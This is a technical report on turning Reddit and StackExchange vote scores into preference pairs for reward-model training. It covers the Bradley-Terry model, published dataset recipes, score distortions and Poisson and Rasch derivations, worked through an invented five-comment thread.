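# Converting vote counts into pairwise preference labels

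## Votes, preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reddit is a public forum divided into topic-specific boards called subreddits, and StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. On both, one user posts a question, other users write answers (comments, on Reddit), and readers vote the answers up or down. Each answer has a public score equal to upvotes minus downvotes, plus 1 on Reddit. People who build training data for language models convert these scores into preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same post, with a label marking the one readers preferred.

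The pairs are used to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and gives the answer a single score. Training adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score higher than the answers they beat. Some papers call it a "preference model". Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores.

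In principle, people could rate the model's outputs themselves during training. Hugging Face's guide *Using LLaMA models with TRL* explains why they mostly don't. Someone would have to send new samples to human raters after every round of optimisation, which would be slow and expensive. A reward model trained on judgments collected beforehand can replace the raters. It could be trained to predict a rating directly, such as a number of stars, but in Hugging Face's experience it works better to show it two candidates and have it predict which one a person would rate higher. This is why the training data needs to be in pairs.

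### Why builders turn to votes

Pairs from paid raters are expensive. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while buyer and vendor work out what they want. Very few developers of open models release such data and explain how they collected it. Votes are free to the builder because readers have already cast them, and public archives of both sites include the scores with the text.

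Votes are also plentiful. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic drew 5.8 million training pairs from StackExchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Their final fine-tuning datasets, with labels closer to the task at hand, typically held thousands to tens of thousands of pairs. They therefore added a stage of preference training on the large public data, after ordinary language-model training and before fine-tuning on the small, expensive set. When that last set had only 500 pairs, the added stage significantly helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. The public data in that experiment also included Wikipedia edits, so the gain can't be credited to votes alone, though Askell and colleagues report that each of the three sources transferred to a variety of final tasks.

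A third attraction of votes is that they apply to answers people wrote for other people. The data card for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023) gives this as the main difference from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which a language model wrote the responses and individual raters chose between them. SHP has 385,000 pairs, compared with the card's figure of 91,000 for HH-RLHF. The card also suggests that the two kinds of text complement each other.

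Another drawback of vote data is that people wrote the answers, whereas a reward model in RLHF has to rate machine-written ones. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* that a model trained only on upvotes gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. On comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions with the help of web search, their upvote-only model picked the preferred answer 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Their more elaborate training methods reached only about 60% on the same comparisons, so votes were probably not the only problem.

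SHP's creators intend their labels to reflect helpfulness, and they warn that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one. Rosset and colleagues call upvotes noisy, since users upvote for various reasons and are influenced by an answer's position on the page, but still treat the higher-voted answer as generally more useful. Votes do seem to carry a real signal about usefulness, mixed with many other influences. How much those influences affect the labels depends largely on how the builder converts the votes.

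### The formula and the loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, and it suits sports teams as well as answers. Each item i has a strength p_i, a positive number, and the chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the usual next step, which is to write each strength as p_i = exp(r_i). The number r_i, here the item's utility, can then take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_i) leaves

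P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r_i − r_j, so the log-odds that i beats j equal the difference in their utilities. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 0.69 means odds of two to one.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Adding 5 to the utility of every answer under one question therefore leaves every probability unchanged, a property that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves. This means that pairs drawn from within single threads can't determine how a good answer in one thread compares with a good answer in another. If the reward model's scores are comparable across questions, that comes from how the network generalises, not from the labels.

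To train a reward model, one replaces the unknown utilities with the numbers the model gives. Write r_good for its number for the preferred answer and r_bad for its number for the other. The loss on the pair, in the form Askell and colleagues use, is

loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the label. Minimizing the average loss makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which is maximum-likelihood estimation. In practice, this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

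Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 1.2 and the other answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 0.69 chance of winning, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be log(1 + exp(0.8)) = 1.17. A model that can't distinguish the answers scores them equally, so its loss is log 2, or 0.69, on every pair.

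When training takes a step on this pair, the push to widen the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That probability is 0.31 if the winning answer has the higher score and 0.69 if the scores are reversed. The push shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. At a gap of 3 the loss is still 0.05, and a wider gap would lower it further. If the label records only which answer won (a hard label), the size of the win has no effect on the push, so for the same score gap, a win by 91 to 90 pushes exactly as hard as a win by 900 to 9.

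The formula is more than seventy years old and still in everyday use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the Bradley-Terry objective for one pass through a set of human preference pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) studies how to weight training examples of uneven quality. It uses the same loss, and reward modelling is its test case partly because preference data is so noisy.

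### What the formula takes for granted

Bradley and Terry modeled contests in which two players meet, one wins, and they may meet again. The closest equivalent for language models is Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers side by side. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. That is enough to estimate a utility for each model directly.

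In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison. N answers therefore come with N/2 comparisons, which is too few to estimate each answer's utility separately, since even the theoretical minimum for that grows like N log N. According to Sun and colleagues, the method still works because the model predicts utilities from features of the text, so evidence about one answer also bears on similar answers. Vote data can offer more pairs per answer, but it too relies on these shared features. It seems to follow that labelling errors unrelated to the text should tend to average out over millions of pairs, while errors that correlate with some feature of the text, such as its length or how quickly someone wrote it, can pass into the reward.

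Sun and colleagues also work out what must be true of human raters for the formula to hold. Each answer has a fixed utility. A rater perceives each answer's utility with a personal bias added, and picks the answer whose perceived utility is higher. If the difference between the two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, independently from case to case, then the share of raters who pick the first answer is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The bias is the only source of chance, and a rater shown the same pair again would make the same choice.

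For votes, it helps to divide these conditions more finely and to add one about how pairs get into the dataset, which gives five assumptions.

1. *Direct comparison*: each label comes from a rater who judged both items. A forum reader can vote on one answer and leave without having seen the other.
2. *Shared utility*: one utility per item describes all raters. If beginners and specialists want different answers to the same question, no single number is right for both.
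3. *Logistic link*: the probability of winning is the logistic function of the utility difference. Biases with a normal distribution would give a different S-shaped curve, that of the Thurstone model of 1927.
4. *Independence*: given the utilities, the outcome of one comparison says nothing about another. Herding, the effect of the score already shown on the votes that follow, is one way for this to fail.
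5. *Ignorable selection*: whether a pair enters the data does not depend on who won. Any filter that consults the scores before it admits a pair puts this in doubt.

Ordinary preference data also fits some of these assumptions poorly. Lambert's lecture criticizes the assumption of shared utility because preferences drift, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. But a paid rater who reads two answers side by side at least compares them directly. A pair of forum scores comes from two overlapping crowds of unknown size, so the dataset builder has to argue that the difference between the scores resembles the judgment such a rater would have made.

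### The main recipes

Several teams have published ways of doing this. They differ in almost every detail, and the steps that follow take those details one at a time. In order of appearance:

- 2021: Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, with pairs from StackExchange and Reddit.
- 2023: Stanford's SHP, from 18 subreddits.
- 2023: Hugging Face's StackExchange preference data, also available ready-made in pairs as *StackExchange Paired*, from the Hugging Face user lvwerra.
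- 2023: Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023), a larger successor to SHP that covers both Reddit and StackExchange.
- 2023: Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research, with StackExchange votes as one ingredient among several.
- 2025: *LitBench* (2025), a training set and benchmark for creative writing, from stories on the subreddit r/WritingPrompts.

The practice has continued. *KARMA* (2026) describes reward models built from about 80,000 Reddit posts and 400,000 comments across 14,000 communities. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses LitBench's pairs for training and a separate set of 2,480 LitBench comparisons for testing. When a test label is wrong, a reward model that chose correctly is marked as wrong.

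### One thread, ten pairs

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a question on Reddit receives five comments. Times are in minutes from the first comment, and scores are those shown when the builder collects the thread.

| Comment | Posted at minute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 |
| B | 10 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 90 |
| D | 180 | 60 |
| E | 300 | 4 |

Five comments make ten pairs. The simplest conversion labels every pair and gives the win to the comment with the higher score. A wins four comparisons, C three, D two, B one and E none. No two scores are equal, so the rule decides every pair, and the reward model receives ten labels that together rank the whole thread.

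Some of those labels look more reliable than others. A beats E by 120 to 4, a score ratio (the preferred answer's score divided by the other's) of 30, but A was posted five hours before E, and nobody who voted in those hours could have compared the two. The scores don't account for exposure, the number of readers who saw an answer and could have voted on it. The label preferring C to B looks safer because C was posted fifty minutes after B and still has more than twice its score. A leads C by 120 to 90 with an hour's head start, so its lead might reflect a better answer or just the extra hour.

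The ten labels are also derived from only five scores. If an early burst of votes raised A's score for reasons that had little to do with its quality, all four labels involving A are biased in its favor. A training procedure that treats those labels as independent will count the same error four times.

Which of the ten pairs deserve a label?

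## Choosing posts and reading their scores

Which pairs to label depends on what a score such as A's 120 measures and how a thread like this one gets into a dataset. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, but the platform may have altered it, and an archive may have copied it too early. The text may also have changed since people voted.

### What the number records

Reddit starts every comment at a score of 1 and StackExchange starts every answer at 0, so a score of 5 means four net votes on Reddit and five on StackExchange. SHP-2 keeps this difference in its data. The difference is negligible for scores as high as A's, but it matters for low scores. For example, if one post has three net votes and another has one, the ratio of their scores is 3/1 = 3 on StackExchange and 4/2 = 2 on Reddit.

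Netting also discards the number of people who voted. Suppose a StackExchange question has two answers, F and G. F received 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, so it scores 20. G received 12 upvotes and 2 downvotes, so it scores 10. A conversion that uses only the scores labels F as preferred, even though 86% of the people who voted on G approved of it, against 60% for F. With 100 votes at the same approval share (upvotes divided by all votes), G would score 71. Fourteen votes are a small sample, so G's true share may well be lower, but a builder who sees only the scores can't tell that G had a higher approval share or fewer votes. Netting also gives an answer with 30 upvotes and 30 downvotes the same score, 0, as an answer that nobody voted on.

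For Reddit posts, a builder can often recover the upvote and downvote counts, because Reddit publishes each post's approval share along with its score. If s is the score (upvotes minus downvotes) and a is the approval share, the total number of votes is s / (2a − 1). A post with s = 20 and a = 0.60 therefore received 20 / 0.20 = 100 votes. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015), a study of voting on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, recovers vote counts from these two figures.

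Comments are the harder case, and preference pairs consist of comments. SHP has an `upvote_ratio` field, but Stanford's data card defines it as the share of upvotes on the question. *The Effect of Social Feedback in a Reddit Weight Loss Community* (2016) notes that Reddit's programming interface (API) doesn't expose downvotes. The site showed separate upvote and downvote counts until June 2014, and their removal took this information from both users and builders of preference data. The Daily Dot collected complaints about the change, including one user's argument that the split was important for seeing how people felt in small subreddits, where totals rarely reach 50.

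### Blurred, hidden and stale scores

Reddit alters its public vote figures to mislead spam bots, a practice known as fuzzing. Published accounts disagree about which figures it alters. According to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, until June 2014 Reddit shifted a post's upvotes and downvotes together, which left the score correct. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, call the points system that followed "semi-accurate" and report that Reddit's administrators vouched for the rankings but not necessarily for the scores. As far as they knew, Reddit had not fuzzed the comment scores in their 2013 and 2014 data.

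*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) documents an archive of Reddit whose published files then ran from 2005 to April 2019, and warns that Reddit fuzzes the real scores of both posts and comments. Reddit also changed its scoring in December 2016. Users had repeatedly seen posts' points drop by half before the change, and *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), a news report, describes the new scores as closer to straight vote counts. Copies of the same post saved before and after the change may therefore show different scores.

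None of these accounts gives the size of the blur, but it is more likely to produce a wrong label when two scores are close. Suppose each displayed score is off by −1, 0 or +1, with equal chances. Two comments with true scores of 3 and 2 then appear in the wrong order one time in nine and tied two times in nine, while comments with true scores of 120 and 40 always appear in the right order. If the blur is unrelated to the comments' text, the wrong labels should mostly average out in training, so it seems to be one of the lesser faults in the data.

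Reddit can also hide a score temporarily, and Baumgartner and colleagues list a flag for this among the fields of a post. Hiding helps the builder because readers can't be influenced by a score they can't see. But a builder who collects a thread while its scores are hidden can't assume the recorded numbers are accurate.

A copy made too early can do more damage. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024), a study of the subreddit r/ProgrammerHumor, reports that Pushshift saves posts very soon after they appear and doesn't update them often, so every score had to be fetched again from Reddit. Suppose an archive copied the five-comment thread at minute 320, when A had been collecting votes for more than five hours and E for twenty minutes. E's score of 4 might still rise, but all four labels against E would treat it as final.

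This fault is easy to detect because the archive records when each comment was posted and when Pushshift retrieved it, and the difference is the comment's age when copied. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* reports that more than 95% of the posts in its data had received over 90% of their final votes after 12 hours, and that very little voting happened after a few days. Comments, particularly late ones, may gather votes more slowly, so a minimum age of two or three days seems sensible.

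Askell and colleagues took their Reddit pairs from the Pushshift dump, and they describe neither checking the age of comments when they were copied nor fetching the scores again later. Updating the scores is harder now. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Reddit cut off Pushshift on May 1, 2023 and planned a paid tier for its API starting that June. Copies of the archive up to March 2023 still circulate, and anyone who uses them can at least drop the comments that Pushshift copied too soon after they were posted.

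Editing causes a different mismatch, in which the score is accurate but some of the votes were for an earlier text. Suppose an answer earns 30 upvotes, its author rewrites it, and it then earns 5 more. The dataset pairs a score of 35 with a text that only 5 of those voters could have read before voting. Pushshift marks edited comments with the time of the edit. SHP's rules exclude edited questions but don't mention edited comments, so this mismatch can remain in its data. *A Hybrid LTR-based System via Social Context Embedding for Recommending Solutions* (2026) explains that StackExchange's public data has one file with the current text of every post and another with its revisions. A dataset builder can therefore restore the version that people voted on, or count only the votes cast after the last edit.

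### Dated votes on StackExchange

That second repair needs a date for every vote, which StackExchange supplies and Reddit doesn't. The company has published an anonymized dump of its users' contributions since 2009 (Stack Overflow, *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive*, 2014), and one of its files lists votes. *What is upvotes of users in database schema documentation*, a thread on the network's help forum, shows a typical row. It contains the vote's ID, the post's ID, a code for the type of vote (2 for up, 3 for down) and a date with the time set to midnight. The row doesn't identify the voter. Stack Overflow's *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) describes the same policy for the company's public query tool, which omits voting behavior as sensitive.

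Even without names, the list can reverse a label. F has 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes, and G has 12 and 2. Suppose F was posted on Monday and G on Friday, and that F already had 45 upvotes and 15 downvotes by Thursday night. From Friday on, F received 15 upvotes and 25 downvotes, a net of −10, while G received a net of +10. F's total net score is twice G's, +20 to +10, but G is ahead on the votes cast while readers could see both answers.

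Researchers already use the dates this way. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) splits each answer's score into the votes before and after a chosen time. It uses StackExchange rather than Reddit partly because it treats the StackExchange dump as complete, whereas earlier work had found gaps in the Reddit archive. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) rebuilds the full sequence of upvotes and downvotes on the answers to each question. It drops the votes an answer received after the asker accepted it, because the site used to pin accepted answers to the top of the page and has changed how it displays them several times.

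The list has no voter IDs, so nobody can check whether the people who upvoted G had also judged F. The dates therefore reduce the problem of direct comparison but don't fully solve it. They are also recorded only to the nearest day, which is too coarse for sites where answers often arrive within hours. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analyzed 23 million votes from 250 StackExchange communities and reports a median wait of 2.77 hours for a first answer. If two answers arrive on the same day, the dates can't show which of that day's votes were cast before the second answer was posted.

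Some votes are missing from the dump. Stack Overflow cancels votes that it considers fraudulent, and *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) found that the dump leaves out the history of these removals. This is convenient for anyone who wants a clean final score, but it makes it harder to reconstruct the score that later voters saw, which may have included votes that Stack Overflow has since cancelled. For exposure, *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* lists a view count for each question but not for each answer.

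Recent dumps need more care. *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, a forum post from August 2025, reports two invented entries in each of three site files, one question and one answer, both with a score of 1. An invented question with a single answer can't form a pair, so such entries drop out during conversion. The volunteers who now republish the dump call the fabrication watermarking or data poisoning. In their notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), they say it began with the June 2025 release and did not appear to affect the December one. Users must also now affirm that they don't intend to use the file for LLM training, according to the site's help page, *Data dumps*. Since reward models usually start from a language model, many people building them probably can't give that assurance honestly.

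### Which threads and answers get in

Eligibility rules determine which questions a reward model is trained on, and some also determine which kinds of answer it is trained on. SHP's rules for Reddit first restrict the choice of subreddit. Each needed at least 100,000 subscribers, posts that ask a question or give an instruction, and a culture that values answers for being helpful and at least partly objective. The dataset card contrasts askscience with AskAmericans, where answers are based on personal experience.

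For each subreddit, Stanford's team started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time, because Reddit makes it very difficult to retrieve more. They then used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Each post had to be text rather than a link, date from before 2023, carry no adult-content flag and score at least 10. Comments had to reply directly to the post and score at least 2, so at least one person had upvoted each of them.

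SHP-2 keeps most of these rules for StackExchange but lowers the thresholds, which its builders argue gives the same quality because StackExchange is more strictly moderated. They also include answers with negative scores. They say a negative score on StackExchange probably means the answer is inaccurate or misinformed, which is a useful signal, whereas on Reddit it more likely means the answer is toxic. Including negative scores weakens the argument from timing, because more time on the page can then lower a score as well as raise it.

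| | SHP, Reddit | SHP-2, StackExchange | Askell and colleagues, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 18 subreddits, at least 100,000 subscribers each | Sites with at least 50,000 subscribers | 50 subreddits chosen for quality |
| Question's score | At least 10 | At least 5 | No stated minimum |
| Answer's score | At least 2 | Any except 0 | No stated minimum |
| Edited questions | Excluded | Allowed if the edit came before the answers | No stated rule |
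| Excluded answers | By moderators, deleted users or the asker | By moderators, deleted users or the asker | Deleted comments and comments by bots |

Askell and colleagues relied mainly on choosing subreddits that they believed had the highest data quality. Only four of their fifty are also in SHP: explainlikeimfive, changemyview, askscience and AskHistorians. The others include Showerthoughts, mildlyinteresting and Damnthatsinteresting, where comments probably earn votes more often by being funny or surprising than by being helpful. Their pairs also include replies deep in a conversation, because they compared comment sequences that differ only in the last comment. They deliberately left out AmItheAsshole, which overlaps with a dataset of moral judgments that they used for later fine-tuning. Training on both might have exposed a model to the same material twice, which would have inflated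 its results.

Rules about the question don't use the scores of its answers, so they leave the assumption of ignorable selection more or less intact. They do change the size of the audience and the mix of topics, and the change in the mix can be large. In the weight-loss subreddit r/loseit, half of all posts between 2010 and 2014 had 6 upvotes or fewer, so a minimum of 10 would have removed more than half of its questions. The remaining questions are popular and have many voters, which makes their scores less noisy, but the reward model learns little from ordinary questions that a dozen people read.

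The card doesn't explain the rules about authors. Moderators and askers are probably excluded because moderators often post notices and askers often reply to thank someone or add a detail, rather than to answer the question. Excluding deleted users could bias the sample slightly, because some people may delete their accounts after a hostile reception, and the rule would then remove a few of the worst-received comments.

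The minimum comment score is the rule most likely to distort the Bradley-Terry model, because it filters comments by the same scores that decide the winner of each pair. It removes nothing from the five-comment thread, where even E has a score of 4. If E had scored 1, the rule would have removed four of the ten pairs, all of which E lost. Across a large dataset, the rule most often removes pairs with a very low-scoring loser. The remaining pairs are mostly close contests between acceptable answers, so a reward model trained on them must extrapolate how far a truly bad answer falls below an acceptable one.

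Whether that loss is bad depends on why the comments scored so low. Many may have gone unseen. Glenski and Weninger point out that Reddit displays only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often attract thousands, and SHP deliberately starts from popular posts. Posts show the same pattern. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* cites earlier research which found that users had submitted over half of the popular images on Reddit before, to no response. The minimum score removes a nearly arbitrary label if a comment went unseen, but one of the clearest labels available if people read the comment and disliked it. The two cases can't be told apart by score, since a comment with no votes and a comment with 30 in each direction both stand at 1.

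The minimum is also low enough to let in a lot of noise. The median comment in r/loseit had 2 upvotes, so a minimum of 2 would keep at least half of the comments there, many of them because of a single vote.

StackExchange's negative scores let a dataset builder keep some disliked answers while leaving out unseen ones. SHP-2 does this by excluding only answers with a score of exactly 0, which removes both unvoted answers and those with equal upvotes and downvotes. Askell and colleagues kept the zeros in their StackExchange data and counted every negative answer as −1. An unvoted answer is therefore preferred to any answer with a negative score, and two negative answers never form a pair, however far apart their scores are.

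## When a ratio of votes measures a preference

Suppose the scores are final and unaltered, and nobody edited the comments. In the five-comment thread, C still has 90 points and B has 40. These numbers count approvals, but the Bradley-Terry model requires the odds that C would win a comparison with B. Statisticians can derive these odds from approvals in two ways. If upvotes are rare, the Poisson derivation requires only vote totals. The Rasch derivation works at any upvote rate but requires each reader's own votes.

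### Upvotes as Poisson counts

Suppose n_i readers see answer i, and each upvotes it with probability λ_i, the answer's upvote rate. If upvotes are rare and readers vote independently, the upvote count U_i approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean n_i λ_i. This is a standard model for rare, independent events, and *Poisson and Binomial Trials Discrimination* gives spelling mistakes as an example. Owen (1969), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Rasch's Multiplicative Poisson Model for Misreadings*, credits Georg Rasch with the version in which the mean is a product of two factors. Rasch used it for reading errors.

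Now take a second answer, j, and suppose the two answers received N upvotes between them. To find the chance that k of these went to i, divide the probability of that exact split by the probability that the two Poisson counts add up to N. Most terms cancel and leave a binomial distribution, in which each of the N upvotes goes to i with probability

s = n_i λ_i / (n_i λ_i + n_j λ_j)

If the same number of readers saw each answer, n_i and n_j cancel and s = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with upvote rates as strengths, so an answer's utility is r_i = log λ_i. The odds that an upvote goes to i rather than j are λ_i / λ_j, and their natural estimate is U_i / U_j. The log of the vote ratio therefore estimates the utility difference, r_i − r_j.

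Comments C and B have scores of 90 and 40. Subtracting the point that Reddit gives every comment leaves 89 and 39 votes. If nobody downvoted either comment, the ratio is 2.28 and its log is 0.83. The Bradley-Terry probability for C is then 89/128, or 0.70. The raw score ratio, 90/40 = 2.25, gives nearly the same result.

The 0.70 is the chance that a single upvote goes to C. The chance that C has the higher total after 128 votes would be far closer to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes an equivalent game in which two teams score at random, each at its own constant rate, and the first to score wins. If one team scores twice as fast as the other, it scores first with probability 0.67, as the formula predicts, but it reaches five goals first with probability 0.86. The paper cites a 1990 result by Stern which implies that the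 model moves away from Bradley-Terry towards Thurstone's as the number of goals needed to win grows. A hard label based on final totals resembles the longer game, so its chance of favoring C doesn't follow from the formula with log λ as the utility.

When exposure is unequal, the log of the vote ratio estimates r_i − r_j + log(n_i / n_j). If C had twice as many readers as B, log 2 = 0.69 of the 0.83 gap would come from exposure, leaving 0.13 for quality after rounding. Vote totals alone therefore can't distinguish a better answer from a more widely read one. Psychologists face the same problem with Rasch's count model, where the expected number of correct answers is the person's ability times the easiness of the task. *Algebraic geometry of Poisson regression* (2015) explains that either factor can be estimated absolutely only if the other is fixed.

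### Upvotes as yes-or-no judgments

The Rasch derivation starts with an individual reader. Reader v has a personal threshold t_v, which is low for someone who upvotes generously and high for someone who rarely upvotes. The reader upvotes answer i with probability

P(v upvotes i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − t_v)))

Psychologists call this the Rasch model and normally use it for tests, with test-takers in place of readers and questions in place of answers. The reader's odds of upvoting i are o_i = exp(r_i − t_v). Assume that, for a given reader, the vote on one answer has no effect on the vote on the other. Then

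P(v upvotes only i) = o_i / ((1 + o_i)(1 + o_j))

P(v upvotes only j) = o_j / ((1 + o_i)(1 + o_j))

Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the threshold and gives o_i / o_j = exp(r_i − r_j). Among readers who upvote exactly one of the two answers, the odds in favor of i therefore equal the Bradley-Terry odds, however generous or strict those readers are.

Suppose two new answers, H and K, differ in utility by 0.69. A generous reader upvotes H with probability 0.67 and K with probability 0.50. This reader upvotes only H with probability 0.33 and only K with probability 0.17, a ratio of two to one. For a strict reader whose odds of upvoting any answer are a hundred times lower, the probabilities are 0.0194 for only H and 0.0097 for only K, which is the same ratio. The strict reader upvotes exactly one of the two answers much less often, but such a vote is equally strong evidence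 of which answer is better.

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, used this cancellation to connect yes-or-no responses with paired comparisons. In a paired comparison, the same person judges both items, so a generous mood raises both judgments and cancels out of the difference. With separate yes-or-no responses, the researcher has to remove the person's threshold by calculation, using only the people who responded differently to the two items, because identical responses provide no evidence about which item is better.

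Andrich also describes an experiment in which Wainer, Fairbank and Hough tested whether yes-or-no responses and paired comparisons give the same scale positions. They collected yes-or-no responses to items describing life changes from people in four communities, and found 51 items that fitted the Rasch model and had the same relative positions in all four communities. They then gave five of these items to two groups of students as paired comparisons. The positions from the two methods agreed after the researchers adjusted the zero point and unit of the scale.

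This is encouraging for vote data, but the test was easy because the researchers had already selected items that fitted the model and knew who had responded to what. Adjusting the unit also matters, because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on the size of a utility gap as well as its direction. In *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, Jansen (1984) disputes the equivalence itself, arguing that it depends on an unstated and restrictive assumption about respondents, which probably rarely holds in practice.

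The Poisson and Rasch models are closely related. *A Connection Between Rasch's Item Analysis Model and a Multiplicative Poisson Model* (Tjur, 1980) lets the person effects in the Rasch model vary at random and shows that a slight extension of the resulting model is equivalent to a Poisson model with certain totals held fixed. For forum votes, the two derivations differ in practice in the data they need.

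### Vote totals hide the readers who matter

With a record of each reader's responses, a builder could turn votes into proper comparisons. Psychometricians have worked on methods for this kind of data for decades, including Choppin (1983), in *A Fully Conditional Estimation Procedure for Rasch Model Parameters*. A recent one comes from Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*. It has three steps:

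1. Randomly divide the items each person responded to into pairs, using no item twice.
2. Discard any pair in which the person gave both items the same response.
3. Treat each remaining pair as a comparison and fit the Bradley-Terry model.

Because no response appears in two pairs, the comparisons are independent under the Rasch model. A person who responded to five items contributes at most two comparisons, and a person who responded to only one contributes none. Yang and Ma show that discarding the other possible pairs reduces accuracy only slightly, and they recover some of that accuracy by repeating the random division and averaging the estimates.

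Neither Reddit nor StackExchange publishes the records this method needs. Suppose 100 readers see both H and K, and 60 upvote H while 30 upvote K. The totals don't show how many readers upvoted both, and the odds depend heavily on that number.

| Upvoted both | Upvoted only H | Upvoted only K | Odds for H among readers who upvoted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| 18 | 42 | 12 | 3.5 to 1 |
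| 25 | 35 | 5 | 7 to 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | No reader favors K |

If all 100 readers have the same threshold and follow the Rasch model, about 18 should upvote both answers, since 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. That leaves about 42 who upvote only the more popular answer and 12 who upvote only the other. The odds in favor of the more popular answer are then 3.5 to 1, although the ratio of total upvotes is 2 to 1.

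Vote totals show the direction of a preference more reliably than its strength. In every row, the readers who upvoted only H outnumber those who upvoted only K by 30, because removing the shared upvotes takes the same number from both totals. So if the same people read both answers, the answer with more upvotes is always the one chosen by most of the readers who upvoted only one. A hard label preserves this direction, but a method that treats the score ratio as the strength of the preference also needs an assumption about how many readers upvoted both answers.

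A list of voters' names would solve only part of the problem, because a missing vote can mean either that the reader judged the answer and declined to upvote it or that they never saw it. Suppose answers H and K are equally good, and each gets an upvote from 2% of the people who see it. If 10,000 people see H and only half of them see K, H gets about 200 upvotes and K about 100. Almost all of these voters upvote only one answer, so H appears to win by two to one.

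Treating a ratio of votes as a preference assumes that voters compared the two answers directly. A reader who upvoted answer H before answer K was posted could not have compared them, yet that vote counts the same as one from a reader who saw both answers and judged each separately.

Exams that let candidates choose their questions produce similar gaps. *Parameter Estimation in Rasch Models for Examinee-Selected Items* argues that the missing answers probably can't be ignored, because standard methods may give biased estimates when people choose what to answer. In its simulations, methods that cancel out the person's ability, including pairwise estimation, had advantages. Examiners can apply these methods because they know which questions each candidate attempted, whereas forum builders don't know which answers each reader opened or skipped.

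### When upvotes are rare enough

With only totals available, the builder has to hope that the ratio of upvote rates is close to the Rasch odds. Suppose all readers have the same threshold and upvote the two answers at rates p and q, with p the higher rate. The Rasch odds are

(p / (1 − p)) / (q / (1 − q)) = (p / q) × (1 − q) / (1 − p)

The final factor is the error from using the ratio of totals. It is close to 1 when both rates are low and grows as readers upvote more often. In each row below, one answer receives twice as many upvotes as the other.

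| Upvote rates | Ratio of totals | Rasch odds | Utility gap (log of the odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 2 | 2.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 and 0.15 | 2 | 2.43 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 2 | 3.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 and 0.45 | 2 | 11.00 | 2.40 |

The Poisson estimate of the utility gap is log 2 = 0.69 in every row. This is very close to the Rasch gap at rates of 0.02 and 0.01, but only a little over half of it at 0.60 and 0.30. The Poisson estimate always understates the strength of the preference.

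Another of Hamilton and colleagues' games helps explain the discrepancy. In a sudden-death shoot-out, each team has a fixed chance p of scoring in each round, and play continues until one team scores and the other misses. Each team's chance of winning follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with its strength equal to its odds of scoring, p / (1 − p), rather than its scoring rate p. Each reader of two competing answers can be treated as a round, with an upvote as a score. A reader who upvotes both or neither leaves the contest undecided, and a reader who upvotes only one settles it. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the odds and rates are nearly equal.

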